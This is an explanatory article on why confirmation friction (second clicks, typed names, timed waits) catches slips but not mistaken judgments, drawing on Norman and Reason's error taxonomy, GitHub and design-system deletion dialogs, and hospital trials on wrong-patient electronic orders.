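# Why confirmation friction catches slips but not mistaken judgments

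## What is the difference between a slip and a mistake?

Confirmation friction is extra effort or delay that a designer places between a request and its execution, like a second click, a typed word, or a timed wait. It usually guards actions that people cannot easily reverse, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. How much it protects people depends on the kind of error they have made. Since at least 1980, psychologists have sorted errors by whether the action matched the person's intention. A slip is an action that departs from what the person meant to do, while a mistake is an action that goes as meant but follows from a wrong intention.

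An engineer opens a list of databases to delete orders-1, which nobody needs any more, but clicks one row too low and deletes orders-2, which holds the company's live orders. This misclick is a slip. If the engineer had instead chosen orders-2 deliberately, wrongly believing it was a spare copy of orders-1, the deletion would have been a mistake. The same database disappears in both cases, and a log of the deletions would look identical.

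The terms come mainly from the psychologist Donald Norman. In *Errors in Human Performance*, Norman (1980) called an error in forming an intention a mistake and an error in carrying it out a slip. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) defined a slip as the performance of an action that the person did not intend. His 1983 paper on computer systems, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, words the definition slightly differently, saying that the user's intention was proper but the results did not conform to it. Read loosely, that wording would also make the spare-copy deletion a slip, because the engineer properly wanted to tidy up and got a very different result. The relevant intention is the narrower one, to delete orders-2.

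In 1990, the British psychologist James Reason defined an error as a planned series of thoughts or movements that fails to bring about the intended result, when chance is not to blame. Safety courses still teach this definition, including the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, which quotes it. Reason sorted errors into types in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. If a person did not intend to act, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If they intended to act but their actions did not go as planned, they made a slip or a lapse. If their actions went as planned but still missed the goal, the plan was probably inadequate, and they made a mistake.

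A lapse is a failure of memory, as when an engineer means to export a backup before deleting anything but forgets. Norman counted forgotten intentions as slips, while Reason called them lapses.

None of these questions is about the damage. Reason warned against inferring the cause of an error from its consequences. He said managers, journalists and lawyers often do this, because they tend to presume that a fatal accident must have been caused by a huge blunder. Often the cause was an ordinary absent-minded slip. Likewise, the loss of a live database doesn't show that the engineer had misunderstood anything.

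### Skill, rules and knowledge

Slips and mistakes also tend to come from different kinds of mental work. De Montfort University's *Types of Error* summarises three levels of behaviour that the engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished in 1983. Skill-based behaviour consists of well-learned procedures that run with little conscious thought. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar type of situation and applies a stored rule. In knowledge-based behaviour, the person works out what the situation is, sets a goal and plans. The levels interact, and a single task can draw on all of them.

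Reason attached a type of error to each level. At the skill-based level, people know what they are doing but their actions don't go as planned, which produces slips and lapses. At the rule-based level, they think they know what they are doing, but they misapply a good rule, apply a bad one or fail to apply a good one. At the knowledge-based level, the situation is new to them and they have to improvise. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who adjusts an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney trouble but uses the wrong formula has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose, because they don't know that kidney disease requires it, has made a knowledge-based mistake.

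In the spare-copy deletion, the engineer clicks as intended, but the error could belong to either of the upper levels. The engineer may have followed a rule that has worked for years, that a database with a number at the end of its name is a duplicate, in a case where it doesn't hold. Reason's comparable example is a family doctor who, during a flu epidemic, fails to see that a feverish child has meningitis. Or the engineer may be new to the system and have reasoned, from the little the screen shows, that orders-2 must be idle.

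Slips and lapses plausibly outnumber mistakes, though the size of the gap is unknown. MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, the notes for a class on interface design, puts the chance of error at typically 1 to 5 per cent for each step of a learned procedure and much higher for a step of problem-solving. According to the notes, slips and lapses are still more common overall because people spend most of their time on learned procedures. The notes mention statistics that make slips and lapses 60 per cent of all errors, without naming a source, and add that the share depends heavily on context. *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* counted 16 slips and lapses and five mistakes in nurses' own accounts of errors in giving drugs, though such accounts depend on what the nurses noticed and chose to tell. Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents but declined to give percentages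 because observers are selective in what they record. If slips are the majority, a safeguard that stops only slips may still be worthwhile.

### Capture, description and mode slips

Norman divided slips further by their causes, and three of his types matter for dangerous commands.

In a capture slip, a familiar habit replaces the action that the person intended. Norman explains that a practised person has to specify an action only at the top level ("drive home"), and the component movements then run largely by themselves, with attention needed only at a few choice points. His example was a trip to the fish store along a route almost identical to his route home. He had to keep the detour in mind until the junction, and if he forgot it, he would drive home out of habit without the fish. MIT notes that in the text editor vi, the command to save a file begins with the same keystrokes as the command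 to save and quit, and people who only want to save find that they have quit. Reason estimated that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of strong habits. One such slip killed six people in Wales in 1982, when a bus driver took a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker.

Confirmation steps are themselves prone to capture slips. Johnson (2020), in *Designing with the Mind in Mind*, describes a person who closes a document after an hour of editing, sees a prompt about closing without saving, and clicks Yes without thinking. The person has answered such prompts so often that clicking Yes has become part of closing a document.

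A description slip is the right action on the wrong object. According to Norman, it happens when a person's mental description of the act is too vague to single out one object, so a similar object also fits. People in his collection put the lid of a sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size of opening, and threw a dirty T-shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in another room. A list of databases with nearly identical names makes the same error easy. The misclick in the opening example may have been a description slip, if the engineer picked out the wrong name. If the engineer was aiming for the right name and missed, Johnson would call it a motor slip.

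In a mode slip, the system is in a different state from the one the person assumes, so an action that would have been right in the assumed state does something else. Norman took the name from text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and could not undo the damage. Today, an engineer with one command window open to a test system and another to the live system might make the same kind of slip by typing a delete command into the live window, thinking it is the test window.

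### A working test

You can tell a slip from a mistake by asking how the person would have responded if a colleague had told them, as they acted, exactly what they were doing. Someone making a slip would have said they didn't mean to do that, while someone making a mistake would have said they did. Told "you are deleting orders-2", the engineer whose pointer landed a row too low would stop, but the engineer who thought orders-2 was a spare copy would agree.

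The test depends on how much the colleague says. If the colleague adds that orders-2 holds the only record of this month's sales, both engineers stop, and the test no longer separates them. The colleague must state the operation and identify its object, including the system it is on, but leave out what the object is for and what depends on it. Norman encountered a related difficulty in explaining how people monitor their own actions. An intention such as driving home is far more abstract than the hand movements that turn the steering wheel, and nobody can compare the two without first describing them at the same level.

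Whether an error counts as a slip or a mistake can depend on how the action is described. The slides for the University of Alberta's *Human Error* lecture list the loss of American Airlines Flight 965, which hit a mountain on its approach to Cali, Colombia, as an example of a mistake. During the approach, the crew typed R, intending to select a waypoint called Rozo, but the selected waypoint was Romeo. They would have agreed if told they were typing R, but surely not if told they were setting a course for Romeo. That step is therefore a slip when described by the waypoint actually selected, even if the crew made mistakes elsewhere in the approach.

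The engineer with two windows raises the same problem. The engineer has a false belief about which window is which, and false beliefs are supposed to mark mistakes. Norman's own writings conflict here. He wrote in his 1980 report that mistakes arise when a person misclassifies the situation, but in his 1981 article he defined mode errors as erroneous classifications of the situation and counted them as slips. He conceded in the article that in such cases the intention and its execution are both sound, and that the person has specified the situation wrongly. The working test settles the matter by convention. Told "you are deleting this database on the live system", the engineer would say that this is not what they meant, so the error is a slip. But if a colleague had given only the database's name, which might be the same on both systems, the engineer would have said yes.

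Some errors are hard to classify even when they are described carefully. One of the nurses in the mental health study gave a patient co-codamol just after his prescription had changed to codeine. She remembered seeing the codeine, but she was busy and thought of him as someone who had been on co-codamol since he arrived. The study classifies this as a slip, meaning a failure of routine skill, and it can fairly be read as a capture slip. Yet if a colleague had said "you are giving him co-codamol", she might well have replied that this was his drug. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* likewise found that some hospital prescribing errors fitted more than one of its categories.

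A single event can also be both a slip and a mistake when more than one person's intentions are involved. In January 2018 the state of Hawaii sent its residents a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and Johnson finds it unclear whether this was a slip or a mistake. State officials had planned a drill, so from their side the real alert was a slip, because they had not intended it. The employee who sent it had not realised that it was a drill and meant to send a real alert, so from his side it was a mistake.

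### The claim about confirmation friction

That complication becomes routine when software proposes the action and a person only approves it. An agent is an AI system that carries out actions with tools, such as running commands or changing files. An approver is the person who must allow or refuse an action. When the engineer deletes a database by hand, the engineer is both requester and approver. When an agent proposes the deletion, the approver did not form the plan but can still make either type of error. The approver makes a slip by pressing the approve button while meaning to refuse, and a mistake by approving on purpose while misunderstanding what will happen.

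Designers often assume, roughly, that confirmation friction stops slips but does little against mistakes. *Errors*, an entry in a pocket handbook of design principles, recommends confirmations for reducing slips. For reducing mistakes, it lists clear feedback, good mappings between controls and effects, and training. Similarly, Johnson includes a prompt to confirm among his remedies for capture slips, while his main remedy for mistakes is accurate information that people can easily understand.

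A confirmation step gives an engineer who misclicked a chance to notice that they selected the wrong object, but an engineer who mistakenly believes that orders-2 is a spare copy sees the object they meant to select. Making the step longer or more laborious won't change that belief unless the extra work shows them a fact that contradicts it.

Either half of the claim could be wrong on its own. People may learn to perform even a laborious step by habit, and friction would then miss slips too. Some kinds of friction may also prompt a person to re-examine the belief behind the request, in which case it would be too strong to say that friction "does little" about mistaken judgments.

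## What does a typed-name confirmation actually check?

Typed-name confirmation checks only whether two pieces of text match. When an engineer asks to delete a database called orders-2, a dialog opens with an empty text box, and the final button stays disabled until the engineer types "orders-2". The software can't tell whether the engineer knows what they are deleting. What we can infer from a match depends on where the engineer got the text they typed.

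### Interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts

A typed-name box is a forcing function, a design constraint that blocks the next step until a condition is met. Another example is a car that won't start without its key. *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) describes three types of forcing function, using terms from safety engineering.

An interlock makes operations happen in the right order. A microwave oven, for example, cuts its power the instant someone opens the door, so nobody can reach inside while it is running. A lock-in stops someone from ending something too early or from leaving, as a playpen does for a baby. A lockout keeps people away from a danger or prevents an event from starting. In many public buildings in the United States, a gate on the ground-floor landing stops people fleeing a fire from running down into the basement. The pin in a fire extinguisher is also a lockout,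 because the extinguisher can't discharge until someone pulls the pin.

The typed-name box works much like the extinguisher's pin. Both block an event until a person does something they are unlikely to do by accident, whether or not the event is a good idea. Once the pin is out, the extinguisher will discharge even if there is no fire. The microwave's interlock, by contrast, responds to the position of the door, which is what matters for safety. It protects a cook who wrongly believes the oven is off just as well as one who is careless. Lockton, in *Eight design patterns for errorproofing*, makes a similar point about a milling machine that won't start until its guard is in place, whatever the operator thinks about safety.

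The typed-name box checks only the text typed into it, so it doesn't catch the error of an engineer who thinks orders-2 is a spare copy when the database actually holds live orders.

Some physical forcing functions have the same limitation. Trains and lawnmowers often have a dead man's switch, which the operator must hold down to keep the machine running. It is meant to establish that the operator is conscious and in control, but it only senses pressure. Norman reports that some operators tied the control down or put a heavy weight on the pedal. Designers responded with switches that require medium pressure, repeated presses or answers to queries. A typed name is a similar stand-in, and people have found ways to supply it without much thought.

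Software can have true interlocks too. Cloudscape Design System's *Delete with additional confirmation* (2020), guidance from Amazon Web Services, advises designers to disable both the text box and the delete button until the user has completed any other step required before deletion, such as disabling the resource. An engineer who had to disconnect every application from orders-2 before deleting it would have to deal with the actual state of the database, which typing its name doesn't require.

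### Deleting a repository on GitHub

GitHub is a service that hosts software projects in repositories, each of which holds a project's files and their history. GitHub's *Deleting a repository* sets out the procedure:

1. Open the repository's main page and click "Settings".
2. Scroll down to a section called "Danger Zone" and click "Delete this repository".
3. Click "I want to delete this repository".
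4. Read the warnings and click "I have read and understand these effects".
5. Type the name of the repository into a text box.
6. Click "Delete this repository".

GitHub asks for the typing to "verify that you're deleting the correct repository", so it is meant to catch a person who has opened the wrong repository's settings, perhaps because two names look alike. The previous section called this a description slip. GitHub doesn't claim that the typing checks whether the person understands what will happen.

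The button in step 4 does concern understanding, but people can click it without reading. The effects are also easy to get wrong. Deleting a private repository also deletes all of its forks, which are copies that other people have made to work on, while deleting a public repository leaves its forks in place. A manager who has only deleted public repositories might assume that colleagues' forks of a private one will survive too. The manager would still type the right name, because they meant to delete that repository and were wrong only about its forks.

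GitHub does check whether the person has permission to delete the repository. Only owners and administrators can delete one, and an organisation's policy may stop even them. This keeps outsiders from deleting anything, but the people most likely to delete the wrong repository have permission to do so.

An older version of GitHub's instructions told people to read the warnings, type the name and then click a button whose label began "I understand the consequences". The current procedure has two more clicks, and the acknowledgement comes before the typing. The stated reason for the typing is the same in both versions.

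### Four designs compared

Suppose the engineer means to delete orders-1 but has selected orders-2. To detect the slip, the software needs evidence, separate from the selection, of which database the engineer meant. Common designs usually don't collect any.

The lightest design is a second click. Ponamarev (2024), in *How To Manage Dangerous Actions In User Interfaces*, describes a version in Zapier and Typefully, where the delete button changes its label after the first click and deletes only after a second. He recommends it for non-critical actions that people might trigger by a misclick. Other designers objected that a double-click would get through, and he suggests a delay of 100 to 200 milliseconds to prevent that. A second click protects against a stray click, since few people hit the same button twice by accident. But it carries no information about the object, because the same click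 confirms deleting orders-1 or orders-2.

Another design requires a fixed word. Resend, an email service, makes customers type DELETE before they delete an API key, a credential that lets their programs use the service. ConvertKit, which runs newsletters, has them type DO IT before they remove subscribers. The default in Cloudscape Design System is the word "confirm", in capitals or lower case. UX Movement, a publication about interface design, argues that once a user has typed "delete" there can be no doubt that they want to delete. That is reasonable for the operation, since someone who meant to archive something has a good reason to stop when asked to type DELETE. But "confirm" and DO IT would fit any operation, and none of these words identifies an object. The engineer may be sure about deleting a database and still have the wrong one selected. Resend and Cloudscape show the object's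 name in bold in the dialog, so an attentive person may spot the error, but they can type the word without looking at the name.

A typed-name confirmation usually shows the name the user has to type. In Vercel's *Destructive Action Modal*, part of the web-hosting company's design guide, the prompt contains the project's name, and the button stays disabled until the typed text matches it exactly. The guide calls typing the name the "canonical signal that the user knows which thing they're acting on". This is an overstatement, because the user can copy the name from the prompt. An engineer who wants to delete orders-1 but has selected orders-2 is told to type "orders-2", does so, and gets a match. The software compares the typed text with the selected database's name, so it can detect only typing errors.

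Copying the name may still help, because the engineer has to look at it closely and might notice the 2 while typing. In that case the engineer, rather than the check, detects the slip, and only experiments can show how often that happens. The interface designer Aza Raskin was sceptical. In List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, he discussed Guild Wars, a game in which players must type a character's name before deleting the character. He argued that such a task distracts people from considering whether they want to throw away their work, but he offered no measurements. His argument is more persuasive for the decision to delete than for the choice of what to delete, since someone concentrating on spelling a name is at least looking at it.

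A stricter design would hide the name and have the engineer type it from memory. An engineer who meant to delete orders-1 but selected orders-2 would type "orders-1", and the software would find the mismatch and keep the button disabled. The software itself can detect this slip because the engineer types the name they intended, not the one they selected.

This only works if people can remember the names. Hardly anyone could type CMRVMLFVHDVHU0, an example identifier in Cloudscape's guide, from memory. A person who can't remember a name will look it up, possibly on the page behind the dialog, and will be copying again. The name also has to be unique. If the test system and the live system each have a database called orders-2, an engineer working in the wrong window will remember the name correctly and delete the wrong database. Requiring a longer name that includes the location can reduce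 this problem. The Chrome Web Store page for the browser add-on *GitHub Confirm It* gives GitHub's required text as the username followed by the repository's name, so two repositories with the same name but different owners would need different text.

The table compares the designs on three errors.

| Design | A stray click on "Delete" | Selecting orders-2 while meaning orders-1 | Choosing orders-2 in the belief that it is a spare copy |
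|---|---|---|---|
| Second click | Stops it, unless the person double-clicks | Stops it only if the person notices | Lets it through |
| Fixed word | Stops it | Stops it only if the person notices | Lets it through |
| Name copied from the screen | Stops it | Stops it only if the person notices | Lets it through |
| Name recalled from memory | Stops it | Stops it, if the names differ and the person remembers correctly | Lets it through |

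Even typing the name from memory doesn't catch the error in the last column. An engineer who wrongly believes orders-2 is a spare copy intends to delete it, has selected it and remembers its name, so the typed name matches the selection.

### When designers are told to require typing

Several large software companies' design systems, which are shared rules and components for their interfaces, cover typed confirmation. Primer's *Delete*, from GitHub's design system, ties friction to the damage an error would do. It recommends typing for irreversible actions that affect a whole repository or organisation, a simple dialog for deleting a single resource, and no confirmation for actions that people can reverse. Its reason is habituation, which means that people pay less attention to a prompt that appears often and nearly always gets the same answer. If people have to confirm routine actions such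 as removing a label, they learn to click through without reading, and the typing step becomes less effective for serious actions.

Cloudscape also reserves typing for severe cases, such as a deletion that could cause an outage or that destroys something the user can't recreate. Vercel rules out typing for routine steps like discarding changes, but uses it for some reversible actions, such as switching off the login that protects a customer's deployments. Primer's rule would require no confirmation there, because the customer can switch the login back on. Vercel's position seems better here, because strangers may view the deployments while the login is off, and switching it back on doesn't undo that.

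None of the three guides cites a trial, so their advice about how much friction to use rests on professional judgment. The advice to require typing only rarely does fit how the step works. People can't learn to type the name by habit, because it changes from one object to the next, but they can learn the routine of finding the name in the prompt and copying it.

The guides also cover the text around the box. Primer advises against a bare "Are you sure?" and says the dialog should state what the deletion will affect and whether it is permanent. Cloudscape says to include how severe the deletion is and what else it will affect. Vercel's sample dialog lists the deployments, domains and settings that will disappear along with the project. This text could correct a person's mistaken belief, which typing the name can't do, but a person can type the name and press the button without reading it.

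### Wrong names, pasted names and add-ons

The check gets weaker still when the required text doesn't identify the item being deleted. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, lets customers keep several repositories inside a larger store called a registry. Versteegh, in *Require entering name of repository before deleting, not registry*, complained that deleting one repository required typing the name of the whole registry. He found this frightening because it implied that the registry itself would be destroyed, and the dialog did not confirm that he was deleting the repository. Every repository in a registry would need the same text, so the registry's name works as a fixed word and can't help anyone notice that they have picked the wrong repository. Customers who have often typed the registry's name to delete a repository might also be less alarmed when the same text would delete the registry.

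An exact-match check can also block people who have made no error. Vercel warns that a browser's translation feature may change the name in the prompt or the text in the box, so the two never match and the button stays disabled. Its guide therefore marks both as text that browsers should not translate.

More often, people probably satisfy the check without typing. Norman observes that forcing functions can be a nuisance in ordinary use and that many people deliberately disable them. In the discussion under Ameen's post *Launching GitHub Confirm It!* (2020), one developer said that she copied and pasted the repository's name into GitHub's box. Another showed that he could drag the name from the prompt into the box instead. Ameen found even pasting tedious, so he built the add-on that the post announces, which fills in the name with a single click.

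Another similar add-on, *Quick Repo Deleter for GitHub*, automates the confirmation steps and, if the user wishes, the last click, according to its Chrome Web Store page. Daniel C's *ghfix*, for Firefox, lets people delete, archive or transfer repositories without typing the name. Hardly anyone seems to use these tools. Their pages list five users for Ameen's add-on, 13 for Quick Repo Deleter and none for ghfix. Pasting the name needs no add-on and is surely more common, though a handful of comments isn't enough to show how common. Many command-line tools also have an option to skip the confirmation.

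Pasting or dragging the name from the prompt turns a typed-name confirmation into a few more clicks. The text always matches because it comes from the dialog for the selected object. The person also no longer has to read the name character by character, which is the only way retyping it could have helped the engineer notice the 2 in orders-2.

Pasting the name from outside the dialog can catch a slip. Suppose a colleague has sent the engineer a written request to delete orders-1, but the engineer opens the dialog for orders-2 and pastes the name from the request. The names don't match, so the button stays disabled. This works as reliably as typing the name from memory, and it also works for identifiers that nobody can remember. Blocking pasting to make people type would remove this check, and the engineer would probably just type the name shown in the prompt.

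## Does effortful confirmation reduce slips?

Hospitals are a good place to test whether extra effort stops slips. When a doctor orders a drug, a scan or a blood test on a computer, the order goes to the patient whose record is open. Ordering with the wrong record open is much like deleting orders-2 when you meant to delete orders-1. Clinicians place so many orders that even a rare slip happens thousands of times a year. The software logs every order, so researchers can count slips with and without a confirmation step.

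*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that ran from December 2010 to June 2011 and divided 4,028 clinicians into three groups. *Our Impact*, Columbia University's web page about the team's research, describes what each group had to do. When clinicians in one group opened the order screen, an alert showed the patient's name, gender and age, which they had to confirm with one click. Another group had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen. The third group placed orders as usual.

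Both steps reduced wrong-patient orders, and the more laborious one reduced them more. Compared with no step, the single click cut the odds by 16 per cent (odds ratio 0.84, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and re-entering the details cut them by 41 per cent (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.50 to 0.71). The click's true effect could have been close to nothing, because the upper end of its interval is near 1, which would mean no difference. The two intervals don't overlap, so it is unlikely that re-entry did better by chance.

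The trial was large enough to detect differences in a rare event. It covered 901,776 ordering sessions, each a run of orders that one clinician places for one patient. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012), a news summary from a patient-safety organisation, reports 3,281,544 individual orders across four hospitals.

### How the researchers counted slips

Researchers can't rely on clinicians to report their own errors. According to Columbia University, voluntary reports had suggested about nine wrong-patient orders a year at an average hospital. Adelman and colleagues instead searched order logs for what they called retract-and-reorder events, in which a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

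The team telephoned clinicians soon after such events to check whether the sequence marked an error. The clinicians confirmed 170 of 223 (76 per cent) as wrong-patient orders, and the rest were false alarms. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a false alarm, in which a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then happens to place the same order for another patient.

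The method found 5,246 wrong-patient orders in the four hospitals' 2009 logs, or 58 per 100,000 orders. One in six clinicians placed at least one, and one in 37 inpatients received an order meant for someone else.

These errors were mostly slips. In the telephone interviews, clinicians attributed 80.6 per cent of them to interruptions and only 10.6 per cent to clicking a neighbouring name on a list. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) explains that interrupted clinicians switched to another patient's record to deal with a question, then forgot to switch back and carried on ordering. This resembles the engineer who types a command into the live window while thinking of the test window. If a colleague had said "you are ordering this for Mrs Jones", the clinician would have stopped.

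### Errors that nobody cancels

A retract-and-reorder event requires the clinician to notice the error quickly. People tend to notice slips because the result doesn't match what they meant to do. They have no such cue when they make a mistake.

Suppose a doctor mixes up two laboratory reports and believes that Mrs Jones has an infection that is really her neighbour's. The doctor opens Mrs Jones's record, correctly enters her initials, gender and age, and orders an antibiotic. Re-entry doesn't stop the order, because the doctor means to treat Mrs Jones. The researchers would count the error only if somebody pointed out the mix-up within 10 minutes and the doctor then cancelled the order and placed it for the neighbour. The measure can pick up an occasional mistake this way, but far too few to show whether a confirmation step reduces them. The trial is good evidence that friction stops slips,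 but it would have produced much the same figures whether or not friction also stopped mistakes, so it isn't evidence that friction fails against them.

Spector and colleagues adapt the method to other errors by also looking for orders that a clinician cancels and replaces for the same patient with a different dose, frequency or drug. They interview the clinicians and sort the causes into errors of execution and errors of planning, which roughly correspond to slips and mistakes. In one year at their health system, clinicians cancelled 385,965 orders within half an hour. They placed 11,537 of those orders again for another patient, and 112,114 again for the same patient with some detail changed. Wrong-patient slips are thus a small part of what clinicians correct soon after ordering, although not every changed order was an error.

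Because the count relies on clinicians noticing their errors, it could also be misleading even for slips. A confirmation step could lower the count by preventing wrong orders, or by making clinicians less watchful afterwards if they trust the step to have caught any problem. In the second case, more wrong orders would reach patients even as the count fell. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, reviewed 15 studies and found very little about how clinicians notice their own errors, so it is hard to say how large this effect might be.

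Spector and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that errors caught in time have the same causes as errors that do harm, and are up to 100 times as common. This argument is reasonable for slips, since a clinician interrupted mid-order can end up in the wrong record whether or not they notice later. It doesn't extend to mistakes, because clinicians seldom catch their own mistakes within minutes.

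### What the extra effort does

The trial doesn't show why re-entry worked better than a click. Re-entry took longer, made the clinician deal with each detail in turn, and gave the software something to compare with the record. The comparison helps only if the clinician enters the details of the patient they have in mind. A clinician who copies the details from the open record will always get a match, like the engineer who copies "orders-2" from the prompt.

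A smaller study suggests that the person often catches the slip before the software can. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar step at St Barnabas Hospital in the Bronx. At the start of each session, clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth. If the details didn't match, the software let them try again in case they had mistyped, then blocked the order after a second mismatch. Clinicians told the researchers that the prompt made them realise they had the wrong patient before they had typed anything, so they cancelled the session and picked the right patient. These remarks were informal, but they fit the idea that the prompt helps by making people check which patient they have selected.

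Retract-and-reorder events in the emergency department fell 35 per cent, from 6.125 a week to 4. This is weaker evidence than the randomised trial, because the study had no control group and compared an earlier period with eight weeks in late 2015 that had only 32 events. The department's share of all such events in the health system also fell, from 37 to 19 per cent. The department's 35 per cent drop alone would have brought its share down only to about 28 per cent, so events elsewhere had apparently become more frequent. Perhaps the department would have got worse too without the new step, or perhaps the numbers vary a lot between periods.

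The step could also block correct orders. During testing, a fault prevented clinicians who had misidentified a patient from ordering for that patient for the rest of the visit. The team fixed the fault.

### A timed wait, and two years of use

Green and colleagues tested a different kind of friction in five emergency departments in New York City. At the start of each ordering session, a dialog showed the patient's full name, date of birth and record number. Clinicians didn't have to type anything, but they couldn't close the dialog for 2.5 seconds. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research for doctors, reports that wrong-patient orders fell by 30 per cent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders. The reduction held up when the researchers compared the departments with hospital inpatients.

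The team followed the departments for two years, long enough for habituation to set in, a common form of which is known in hospitals as alert fatigue. The timed dialog could easily have caused it, because the dialog appeared in every session and the patient was almost always the right one. If clinicians had learned to wait out the delay without reading, the benefit should have largely disappeared.

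After two years, the rate of wrong-patient orders was still 24.8 per cent lower than before the dialog, compared with 30 per cent lower at the start. Some habituation may explain the difference, but staff, software and workloads can all change in two years, and any of these could have raised or lowered the rate. The result counts against the view that people soon stop paying attention to any prompt they see every day.

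The time clinicians spent on the dialog also suggests that some of them kept reading. They took 4.2 seconds on average, well over the compulsory 2.5. When they reported that they had the wrong patient, they took 4.9 seconds, compared with 4.1 otherwise. They may have spent the extra time recognising the error, or merely deciding what to do about it. At St Barnabas, clinicians who knew the re-entry step well took about 4.0 seconds to complete it, compared with 6.2 in the first observations. They may have become quicker at typing or started to look less carefully.

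*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that clinicians in Green's study backed out of about one session in 200 because they had selected the wrong patient. They caught these errors before ordering anything, which partly answers the worry that a confirmation step might only make people less watchful later. However, the step probably doesn't account for all of those catches. Clinicians backed out of about 5 sessions per 1,000, while the measured fall in wrong-patient orders was 0.6 per 1,000 orders. That gap is large even allowing for several orders in a session, so many of these clinicians would probably have noticed the error without the dialog.

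The percentages for the three steps aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish that a short wait does nearly as well as typing. Green's departments started with more than three times the error rate of Adelman's hospitals, and Green's study compared periods of time instead of randomising clinicians. The figures do show that a compulsory pause with the right information on the screen can help people even if they retype none of it. The randomised trial tested re-entry for only about half a year, so it can't show whether the larger benefit lasts as long.

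NEJM Journal Watch reports that the pause added an average of 2.1 minutes to each shift and took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for every error it averted. Re-entry seems to take about as much time per error. The St Barnabas paper gives the extra time in Adelman's trial as 6.6 seconds. The trial had about 27,500 sessions per 100,000 orders, so re-entry would take about 50 hours over that many orders. If it prevented 40 per cent of the 58 wrong-patient orders in the 2009 baseline, it would prevent about 23, at a rough estimate of two hours each. A few seconds add up when people confirm something all day, but they would hardly matter to an engineer who deletes a database twice a year.

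Clinicians already face many other prompts. In interviews covered by Garrod and colleagues' review, they complained that clicking through so many steps gave them "clicking fatigue", and slow screens led to inattentive clicking. None of these results rules out the possibility that a new confirmation step holds people's attention but makes them less attentive to the next one.

### An obstacle that didn't help

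If interruptions leave clinicians in the wrong record, an obvious remedy is to stop them from opening several at once. In 2016, US government guidance on patient identification recommended that software show only one record at a time. To look at another patient, a clinician would have to leave the first record, which takes more effort than switching windows.

Spector and colleagues describe a later randomised trial by Adelman's group that tested this advice. Between October 2015 and April 2017, the group assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of either one or four open records. The clinicians placed 12.1 million orders. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit, a difference that chance could easily explain (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.90 to 1.20).

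Clinicians who were free to open four records completed 66 per cent of their sessions with only one open. The two groups therefore worked in much the same way most of the time, and the trial could have missed a benefit. In emergency departments, though, this group had more than one record open in about two-thirds of sessions, and the strict limit made no measurable difference there either.

The limit made it harder to open a second record, but it didn't prompt clinicians to recheck whose record was open when they placed an order. Someone who left Mrs Jones's record to answer a question about Mr Smith could still forget to go back. Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians also got around such restrictions by using colleagues' logins or giving orders verbally, both of which create new risks.

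### Photographs and distinct names

If people catch slips by looking at who the patient is, making the patient easier to recognise should help even without a confirmation step. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied an emergency department in Boston that began photographing patients at registration. The photograph appeared in the banner at the top of the record, and clinicians didn't have to click on or close it.

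The study covered 2.56 million orders, 23 per cent of them placed with a photograph displayed. There were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders with a photograph and 186 per 100,000 without. After adjustment for differences between patients, clinicians and shifts, the odds of an event were 43 per cent lower when a photograph was displayed (odds ratio 0.57, interval 0.52 to 0.61). This difference is about as large as the effect of re-entry in the randomised trial, and the photographs took no extra time from clinicians.

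Staff did not choose at random which patients to photograph, so other differences between the patients could explain some of the gap. For instance, staff were less likely to photograph the sickest patients. But clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors with these patients, so this difference should have made photographs look less useful. The association grew stronger when the researchers adjusted for this and other factors.

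*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in three children's hospitals in the south-eastern United States. Across 3.4 million ordering sessions, the odds of an event were 40 per cent lower for patients with photographs (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.48 to 0.75). The overall rate also fell, from 31.9 to 24.3 per 100,000 sessions, after the hospitals introduced photographs throughout. This study wasn't randomised either, and clinicians may have been interrupted less, or differently, when treating children with photographs. The hospitals didn't photograph babies under six months old, who are among the hardest patients to tell apart.

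Both studies rely on retract-and-reorder, which depends on people noticing their errors. Weatherford and colleagues cite evidence from a simulated clinic, where participants recognised sooner that they were in the wrong record when it included a photograph. A photograph also stays on the screen after the clinician has placed the order. If it helped people notice errors at that stage, it would increase the number of cancelled orders, so the studies might understate its benefit.

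More distinctive names can also reduce slips. Many hospitals used to give newborns temporary names such as Babygirl Jackson and Babygirl Johnson, which invite description slips much as orders-1 and orders-2 do. Adelman's group changed the names in a 50-bed intensive care unit for newborns to include the mother's first name, as in Wendysgirl Jackson. Columbia University reports that the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 per cent, though this was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have contributed. The change removes a cause of the slip instead of relying on a later step to catch it.

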